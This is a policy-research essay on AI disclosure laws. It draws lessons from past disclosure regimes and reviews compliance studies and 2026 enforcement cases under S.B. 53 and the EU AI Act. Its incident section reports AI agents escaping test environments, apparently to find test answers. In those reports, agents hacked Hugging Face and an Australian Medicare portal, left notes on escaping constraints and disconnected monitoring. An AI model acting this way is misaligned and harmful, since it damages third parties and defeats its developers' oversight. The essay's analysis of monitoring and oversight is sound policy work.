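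Cohen, who co-wrote the 1997 study, later warned in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001) that nobody can assume the inventory's success will carry over to another disclosure programme without knowing why the inventory worked. He also pointed out that a company could improve its figures by turning a polluting subsidiary into an outside supplier, though the pollution would continue under another company's name.

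Legislatures are about to repeat the baseline problem with AI incidents. If California receives 20 incident reports in 2027 and 10 in 2028, nobody will know whether developers became safer, because no reliable count exists from before the law. An office that wants to evaluate its law should ask developers now for the incidents they recorded in earlier years, even if the answers are incomplete.

### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

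In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards to display in their windows. Inspectors had been scoring the restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied 13,544 restaurants and found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B.

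Higher scores might reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illnesses with other digestive disorders. They estimated that restaurant grades cut admissions for food-related illness by 20%, which became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 places worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates that later researchers identified.

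*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the earlier result, that restaurant grades in Los Angeles reduced illness, didn't hold up. The researchers extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region. In 1998, reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants.

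Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, yet the analysis found an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles. They also found that the model wrongly assumed food-related illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Food-related illnesses had fallen there, while other digestive disorders had risen. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

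Jin and Leslie replied that illness had still fallen more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, but they agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California wasn't significant. Ho and colleagues tested for regional spillovers, such as grades improving restaurants in nearby counties through chains that operate across county lines, and found no significant sign of them. The southern counties are the better comparison because the outbreak hit the south of the state and not the north, so the case that grades prevented illness is now weak.

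Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so restaurants may well have worked harder for their grades. It is less clear whether a better grade means safer food. The Transparency Policy Project reports grade inflation in San Diego and some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. Legislators governing AI could easily make the mistake of treating higher scores on a safety test as proof of less harm. A legislature that requires the scores should also collect separate data on harm, preferably from people who don't know the scores.

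### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on how many patients died after heart bypass surgery. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national Medicare data to compare these states with the rest of the country. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also made hospitals more selective about whom they operated on. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals did fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. Overall, Dranove and colleagues found higher spending and worse health, particularly among sicker patients.

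Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying and 10 who each have a 20% risk. On average, 3.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the 10 high-risk patients, the published death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%, although no patient is better off. If each of those 10 has a 30% risk of dying without surgery, turning them away leads to one more death on average. The report cards did adjust for how ill patients were, but doctors can see warning signs that the adjustment leaves out.

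The study covers report cards in two states during the first few years after they appeared, and Dranove and colleagues claim only that the cards did harm in the short run. Better adjustment for risk, or more time for patients to find the best hospitals, might have changed the result. Even so, the comparison with other states makes it hard to attribute the change in who got surgery to a national trend.

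An AI developer under pressure to report few incidents could also turn away difficult cases. For example, it might refuse to let vaccine researchers use its model for work on dangerous viruses because their requests resemble misuse, even if that work would make people safer. Or it might monitor its model less and so discover fewer incidents. Less monitoring is more worrying because it would lower the number of reported incidents while increasing the actual risk.

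### Deadlines for drug approval

Until the early 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took years to review new medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and the agency aims to decide on 90% of applications within a target time, originally 12 months and later 10 (six for priority drugs). KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted that no law forces the agency to meet the target. But the agency could lose funding if it misses the target, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

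Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the unintended effects of this speed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They found that, after 1992, approvals bunched in the two months before each deadline. Of the drugs approved in those two months, 14% later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs.

The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but said the agency had missed many too. He corrected the data, added newer cases and published everything online. The gap narrowed slightly but remained large, with 15% of 88 drugs approved close to the deadline compared with 5% of 226 others, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms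 safety flags for last-minute meds*.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few reclassified warnings can change the result noticeably. A bigger weakness is that drugs weren't split between the groups at random. Reviewers can approve an easy drug early, while a drug with worrying data takes longer and is more likely to reach the deadline. The bunching is therefore good evidence that deadlines change when officials decide, but weaker evidence that haste caused the safety problems. The comparison also leaves out the benefit to patients who got a good drug sooner.

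An AI licensing agency would face a much tighter deadline if it kept to the 30 days in the June 2026 executive order, and several developers might submit models in the same month. A legislature that sets a deadline should fund enough testers to meet it and let the agency pause the review period when a developer hasn't supplied the access or data it needs. The legislature should also decide what happens if the agency misses the deadline, because automatic approval would reward developers for being slow to answer questions.

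### Hearings and presidential approval

The evidence on oversight mostly concerns agencies and presidents, so it applies only indirectly to AI companies. Brian Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that agency failures that led to a congressional hearing were less likely to recur than similar failures that didn't. This is some evidence that hearings change what agencies do. But committees choose which failures to investigate, and they may pick ones already in the news that the agency would have fixed anyway.

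In *Investigating the President* (2016), political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler found that 20 extra days of investigative hearings in a month lowered the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. Unpopular presidents may attract more investigations, which would produce the same pattern, so Kriner and Schickler also ran survey experiments. People who read about a congressional investigation became less supportive of the president, which suggests that hearings themselves cause some of the drop in approval.

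Twenty days of hearings would fill nearly every working day in a month, and Congress would probably spend that long on an AI office only if something had gone badly wrong. Routine AI hearings are therefore more likely to work through Feinstein's route, by making officials fix a specific failure, than by hurting the president. For that, the committee needs a failure it can describe and check again later, such as a missed testing deadline, rather than a general worry that the office isn't doing enough.

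### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

Disclosure worked best in these studies when outsiders could check the number, someone acted on it, and the company couldn't easily improve it without improving the thing it measured. Mine injury counts met all three conditions reasonably well. Toxic emissions were hard to check, and surgical death rates were easy to improve by choosing healthier patients.

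Frontier AI only partly meets the first condition. An auditor can check how much computation a developer used or whether it ran a promised test, but nobody can check in the same way whether a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is one in a thousand. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation and recommends a "trust but verify" approach that includes outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. That approach is sensible, but it will verify what developers did much more reliably than how safe their models are.

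The second condition is harder to meet, because AI customers have less reason to act than diners do. A diner who ignores a bad hygiene grade may get food poisoning, but someone who uses a model that could help build a biological weapon is in hardly any more danger from it than someone who doesn't. Even a well-informed customer may therefore choose the cheaper or more capable model. Investors might react to lawsuits and fines, but a catastrophe could do far more harm to the public than to the company. As Bui found with refineries, the most useful readers will probably be officials who can turn the information into rules. New York's office, which can write rules, is better placed to do this than California's.

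How far frontier AI meets the third condition depends on what a law makes developers report.

| What the developer reports | Who could check it | How it could look better without being safer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it followed its safety framework | The attorney general, or auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Replace specific promises with vague ones |
| Scores on tests for dangerous abilities | Outside testers with the same access to the model | Choose easier tests, or try less hard to bring out the abilities |
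| Number of critical safety incidents | Employees who come forward, or outsiders once someone is hurt | Monitor less, or decide that an incident didn't raise the risk enough to count |

Legislatures can make some of these tricks less rewarding. The mining study divided citations by hours of inspection, so a mine didn't look safe just because inspectors rarely visited. An AI office could likewise require developers to report how much of their models' activity they monitor alongside the number of incidents they find. The office could then distinguish a developer that found two incidents after checking 1% of activity from one that found two after checking half. It would still need to verify the monitoring figure, which an auditor can do from the company's records.

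## Studies of whether AI companies comply with disclosure laws

When a company hasn't published something the public expected to see, it may be breaking the law, or the law may not require it. Stricter enforcement helps only if the company is breaking the law. Otherwise, lawmakers have to change what the law requires. Researchers have checked groups of companies against a legal duty or a common standard and found both problems.

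### New York City's hiring law

The oldest evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use an automated tool to have a yearly bias audit and to notify candidates that they use the tool. For *Null Compliance*, by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Fewer than 5% of the 391 employers had posted an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many were required to post one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight can therefore conclude that it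 has no duties under the law. The compliance rate would be 9% if 200 of the employers used covered tools, and 90% if only 20 did.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The responsible department waited for complaints, an approach known as fire-alarm oversight, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

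The department had also reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. This finding is better evidence of non-compliance than the missing reports, because these employers had posted something to check. It still rests on the staff's reading of the law rather than a court's, and it provides little evidence about employers that posted nothing. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

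Some of the law's weaknesses would remain even if every employer obeyed it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, note that it sets no requirements for the data behind an audit and lets auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They sell software for these audits, so they have an interest in stricter rules, but the exclusion does allow an employer to comply fully without revealing anything about bias against a small ethnic group.

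Employers can also make biased results look fair. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) cites an analysis of filed audits which found that some measured the makeup of the group the software passed instead of the rate at which it passed qualified candidates. Suppose 100 men and 200 women apply, all equally qualified, and the software passes 50 of each. The resulting group looks balanced, but men had a 50% chance of passing and women only 25%. The law requires auditors to calculate selection rates, so reporting only the balanced result would probably break the law, although leaving out a tiny group wouldn't.

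Even a good audit may not help the people the law was meant to protect. Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports studied how useful the law was to job seekers. They concluded that applicants cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

### How safety frameworks score

The most detailed comparison of frontier developers is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored the 12 developers that published safety frameworks after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

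All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. None committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. But a developer that matched the best score on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Developers therefore can't easily argue that these stronger promises are impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each one.

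The researchers deliberately used a demanding benchmark, whereas S.B. 53 mostly requires a developer to describe its own approach. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a company meets 18% of its legal duties, and a framework with a very low score could still be legal. But the low scores suggest that a regulator who enforced these frameworks word for word would often have little to enforce.

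The scores also measure only what companies wrote, so a cautious company with a short framework could score below a careless one with a long framework. The rankings depend on which evidence the researchers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch considered wider evidence and gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation of Stelling and colleagues, also helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. The exact ranking therefore deserves less trust than the general finding that the frameworks are vague, which readers can check against the quotations the researchers published for each score.

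The sample leaves out six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had promised a framework but hadn't published one.

### Changes that developers don't announce

A single score can't show whether a company is weakening its promises. S.B. 53 gives developers a reason to weaken them, since vague promises are harder to enforce. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of the same 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a promise covered, what triggered it or who had to act. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

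Developers published accounts of eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. They clearly announced 36% of these changes, mentioned 34% only in general terms, and didn't mention 30% at all. Zhu counts the last two groups as silent, which gives the headline figure of 64%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned models that greatly speed up AI research. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". DeepMind's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A regulator would find it much harder to prove that a model had crossed the new threshold.

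When developers changed an existing promise, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75% of the time. Developers also added 173 new promises, so weakened, removed and moved promises made up just under half of all material changes. Developers failed to clearly announce 70% of the weakened or removed promises, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

The study shows no sign so far that S.B. 53 has made developers more open about changes to their frameworks, or that fear of fines has made them weaken their promises faster. The share of changes that developers didn't clearly announce was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% in the five after. Across all 12 revisions, the share of changed promises that became weaker fell from 78% to 72%. But the study can't rule out either effect, because it covers so few revisions and they come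 from different companies. A company worried about fines may also have loosened its framework before the law took effect.

The coding is the study's main weakness. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks, although the sample included Anthropic's own frameworks. Zhu settled the disputes, and no second person coded independently. The models' codes matched fairly well on whether an account pointed to a change at all, but less well on whether it did so clearly, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Both figures leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

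Most of these unannounced changes were probably legal. S.B. 53 requires developers to publish the new framework with a justification, and the European code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a list of the promises that changed. Zhu recommends requiring one, which would take developers little effort. For one revision, Anthropic's marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but its written notes left two of them unclear.

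### A transparency score that rose and fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their leading models, from training data to economic effects. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell almost to its level in the first index, but the scoring method had changed since then.

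| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original set | Public documents collected by the researchers | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Original set | Reports by the companies | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Revised set | Reports by seven companies, researchers' searches for six | 41 |

The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, but these additions don't explain the whole fall in scores. Scores also dropped at companies covered the year before, by 2 points at Amazon, 5 at Anthropic, 6 at Google, 14 at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. The revised indicators may account for some of these drops. AI21 Labs is a clearer example of a company disclosing less, since it reported its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

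Companies that had signed the European code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This isn't good evidence that the code made them more open, because companies chose whether to sign, and the more open ones may have been more willing to.

IBM scored 95 on the index, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Wan and colleagues think the gap is this wide because some companies give transparency a higher priority than others. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may be better placed than ordinary users to demand answers. Few laws require companies to disclose most of what the index measures, so a low score usually means that a company isn't volunteering information, not that it is breaking the law.

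### Training data in California and Europe

Two laws require developers to describe their training data, and they have produced very different results. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the first responses to California's A.B. 2013. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted statements. In a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, Google acknowledged that the data might include copyrighted material and personal information. OpenAI's statement was similarly general. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item the law lists.

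The researchers judged that none of the three statements was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. This is partly because lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" in the law's wording after companies objected. A court might still find that the shorter statements omit some of the required topics. This was a case study of the largest developers, so it doesn't show how many smaller ones complied.

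The EU requires a summary of training content that follows a six-page template, with separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

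They then scored the five documents with 242 checks. The best, for the Swiss public project Apertus, scored 93% for transparency. Microsoft's scored 33%. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it follows the laws on personal information. A high score means that a developer filled in the template well, not that it revealed a lot. Bria AI did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little detail.

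The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, so a large developer that released one after that without publishing a summary was probably breaking the law. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026, so the January search shows only how developers behaved before they could be fined. It may also have missed some summaries, because the Act doesn't specify one place to publish them.

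Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published summaries for California but apparently not for Europe. The most likely reason is that a few general paragraphs might satisfy California's law, while Europe's law required much more work and regulators there couldn't yet punish companies for skipping it. Counting how many companies had published would make California's law look more successful, although readers would learn far more from a completed European summary.

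Some smaller developers also document their models poorly. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, examined the documentation of 39 models and found that only seven fully described how their developers had selected and prepared the training data. It also warns that a model adapted from another may keep the original's abilities without its documentation. A legislature could require anyone who releases an adapted model to link to the original's summary.

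### What the required reports leave out

A developer could publish every document these laws require and still reveal little about how it builds its next model. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point out that model reports describe individual models at public release, not how much of its research a company has delegated to AI agents. What the public knows about this delegation comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

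Anthropic has reported that its Claude models write more than 90% of the code it adopts. It also reported that AI led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It counts AI as leading when agents do most of a task from a general request while people supervise. OpenAI has reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organisation. These figures measure different things, so nobody can use them to tell which company has delegated more.

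People rarely check the agents' work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of that work a week as possibly harmful, and people review about 50 of them. Automated filtering may well remove mostly false alarms, but outsiders can't tell how many real problems it also removes.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant deliberate flaws in agents' work and report how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The result would be more useful than the amount of code AI writes, because it measures whether anyone would catch a dangerous change. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the results would probably look better than everyday performance. Apollo Research, which published the proposal, has tested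 monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI and might gain work from such a rule, but the gap the proposal addresses exists regardless.

Large developers must already send the states some information about internal use, but the laws don't specify figures like these. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, partly through the private reports that the American and European rules require. New York's office could require some of this reporting under its existing rule-making power.

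### Whether full compliance achieves anything

Shen and colleagues argue that transparency laws can fail in three ways. The law may require the wrong information, nobody may enforce it, or readers may be unable to act on what is disclosed. Perfect compliance would fix only the second problem. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular book needs to be able to search the data, but A.B. 2013 only requires the developer to state whether the data includes copyrighted works. Customers who dislike the answer may have no alternative, because most leading developers train on as much of the internet as they can.

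Disclosing training data honestly can also cost a developer more than the penalty for breaking the law. A.B. 2013 doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcement. The state's attorney general could probably sue under a general law on unfair competition, but for no more than $2,500 per violation. By contrast, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. If a detailed summary of its training data raised a developer's chance of a similar settlement by one in a thousand, the expected cost would be $1.5 million, or 600 times the maximum penalty for one violation. A developer that reasons this way will disclose as little as the law allows, and may prefer to risk the penalty.

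Familiar disclosure laws, such as those for food labels, can have the same problem. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

This argument is strongest for disclosures aimed at consumers and weaker for those aimed at experts and officials, who can do more with them. The Comptroller's staff could find problems in New York's bias audits only because employers had posted the audits, and Zhu could catch DeepMind's change to its threshold only because both versions were public. The alternative to a vague public safety framework might be a secret one, which a developer could weaken without outsiders being able to compare the versions.

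Companies also disclose more when asked specific questions. For the 2024 transparency index, researchers asked companies to report on 100 indicators, and the companies made new information public on an average of about 17 of them. That improvement had partly faded by 2025. Companies can stop answering researchers' questions at any time, which is a reason to make such disclosures compulsory.

Shen and colleagues recommend that disclosure laws give each duty a clear aim, set a common format, and fund one agency to handle enforcement. They would also rely on journalists, researchers and nonprofits to interpret the resulting disclosures for the public. Blankvoort and colleagues scored disclosures that followed a common European template, whereas A.B. 2013 lets each company choose its own format.

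None of these studies measured whether a developer trained or released a model differently because of what it had to publish. The mine-safety research suggests that publicity can change behaviour when inspectors and investors can act on the information. By that standard, S.B. 53 is more likely than A.B. 2013 to change what developers do. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking a published safety promise, while a reader of a training-data summary can often do little except complain.

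## Incidents and enforcement cases under the AI laws

About six weeks after S.B. 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking one of its published safety promises. By early December 2026 California had sued the company, but over a different event and under much older laws. The European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic without opening a formal case. No regulator appears to have fined anyone yet under S.B. 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

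### A disputed promise about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The framework requires special safeguards meant to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

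OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and internal experts indicated that the model didn't have that ability, although the company admitted it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the framework was ambiguous.

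S.B. 53 is supposed to spare courts this kind of scientific argument, because the attorney general only has to show that a company broke its own promises. On the Midas Project's reading, a court would check only the model's risk category and whether the safeguards were in place. On OpenAI's reading, the court would also have to decide how autonomous the model was. Lawmakers could avoid this by telling courts to interpret unclear promises against the developer that wrote them. Developers would then have a reason to clarify their promises before a release, though some would do so by promising less.

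The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no public action on the complaint seems to have followed. Officials may have agreed with OpenAI or may still be investigating. The Midas Project could make its case without a leak or an inside source because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

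In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected it, reported it to the FBI and published an account on 16 July, according to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. The company says it didn't know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

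S.B. 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. Most of the law's incident categories require physical harm or catastrophic damage, and nobody has reported either. The agents' escape might still qualify as deceiving the developer. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but it might not apply here because OpenAI was testing hacking. However, getting out unnoticed isn't necessarily deception, and the behaviour must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

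LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" that the breach was reportable. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the breach fell outside the state's rules. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the local news site Mission Local that S.B. 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office was describing the law in general, not ruling on this case. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same gap.

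Some earlier events at OpenAI look closer to what the law covers. Reuters reported that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. In earlier tests, staff had found monitoring systems disconnected. If models did this to avoid supervision, it could count as deceiving the developer, but OpenAI would still have had to judge that it made a catastrophe more likely.

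### The states' response

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman. None of their states has a frontier AI law, so they relied on consumer-protection and privacy laws. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, not to punish whistleblowers, and to stop testing advanced hacking until it could show it had the tests under control. The letter couldn't force OpenAI to stop the tests, but OpenAI could face penalties in a later lawsuit if it destroyed relevant documents. The attorneys general took their facts from news reports and what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published.

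California announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger the community. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs weeks before the attack that agents had got out, and misled the public about its safeguards.

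These laws probably suit the case better than S.B. 53. The state doesn't need to prove that the incident was reportable or that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. It can also ask a judge to order the company to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged practices, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). S.B. 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. But the Unfair Competition Law limits penalties to $2,500 per violation, so the total may be small unless the court counts many violations.

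The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and it could still use a breach of S.B. 53 as an example of an unlawful practice. But the older laws contain no standards for testing AI models, so if the case goes to trial, a judge may have to decide how carefully a developer should contain a dangerous model, with little guidance from the legislature.

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are allegations by one side in a lawsuit, and OpenAI told Boone that it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

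But according to Mission Local, the outside investigators in the independent inquiry agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew and when. That question is the most likely to decide whether the company was at fault. A legislature that relies on voluntary investigations should expect companies to set similar limits, which is a good reason to give a regulator its own access to staff and records.

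OpenAI also complained that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar breakouts days after OpenAI. Bonta had said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026), so more lawsuits may follow. If they don't, other developers could conclude that the company with the most publicised incident faces the legal consequences for the whole industry.

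OpenAI changed some of its practices before California sued. In August it announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026). The embarrassment in July, the attorneys general's letter and the company's own interest in secure systems could all have contributed. There is little reason to credit S.B. 53 for the changes. OpenAI once fought the law but has since asked California to strengthen it.

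Private groups are using the older law too. In November, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They couldn't have sued for penalties under S.B. 53, because only the attorney general can. But the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups mainly concerned about a future catastrophe.

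### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The BBC and the *New York Times* reported the incident on 23 September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

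None of the five frontier AI laws required OpenAI to warn the Australian government, because each requires reports to the authorities where it was passed. Data-breach laws don't help much, since they usually require the organisation whose data was exposed to report the breach, and it can't do that if it hasn't noticed. A legislature could close this gap by requiring developers to promptly notify the owner of any system that their agents enter without permission. The owner could then check what the agents had seen or changed, even if the incident was too small to interest a safety regulator.

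Such a duty would still depend on the developer noticing the incident. California's complaint lists attacks on a foreign government's health databases among those that OpenAI and others identified after the Hugging Face intrusion, which suggests that OpenAI didn't know about the Australian breach in June. S.B. 53's 15-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report very late and still meet the deadline. Lawmakers therefore need to require monitoring as well as fast reporting.

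The delay also shows how much fire-alarm oversight depends on the victim noticing the intrusion. Hugging Face, an AI company, caught the intruders within days, while the Australian government did not notice for about three months. Many victims of a stray agent will be hospitals, libraries or local councils with fewer security staff than either. In their complaint, the nonprofits mention, for example, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

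Australia doesn't seem to have penalized OpenAI for the breach as of early December. The breach may have had more legal effect in California, where the state is citing the attacks on health databases to argue that Hugging Face wasn't an isolated case.

### The European Commission's first test

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry.

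On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal investigations could open that month. A formal investigation could end in a fine, but opening one wouldn't mean the Commission had found a breach.

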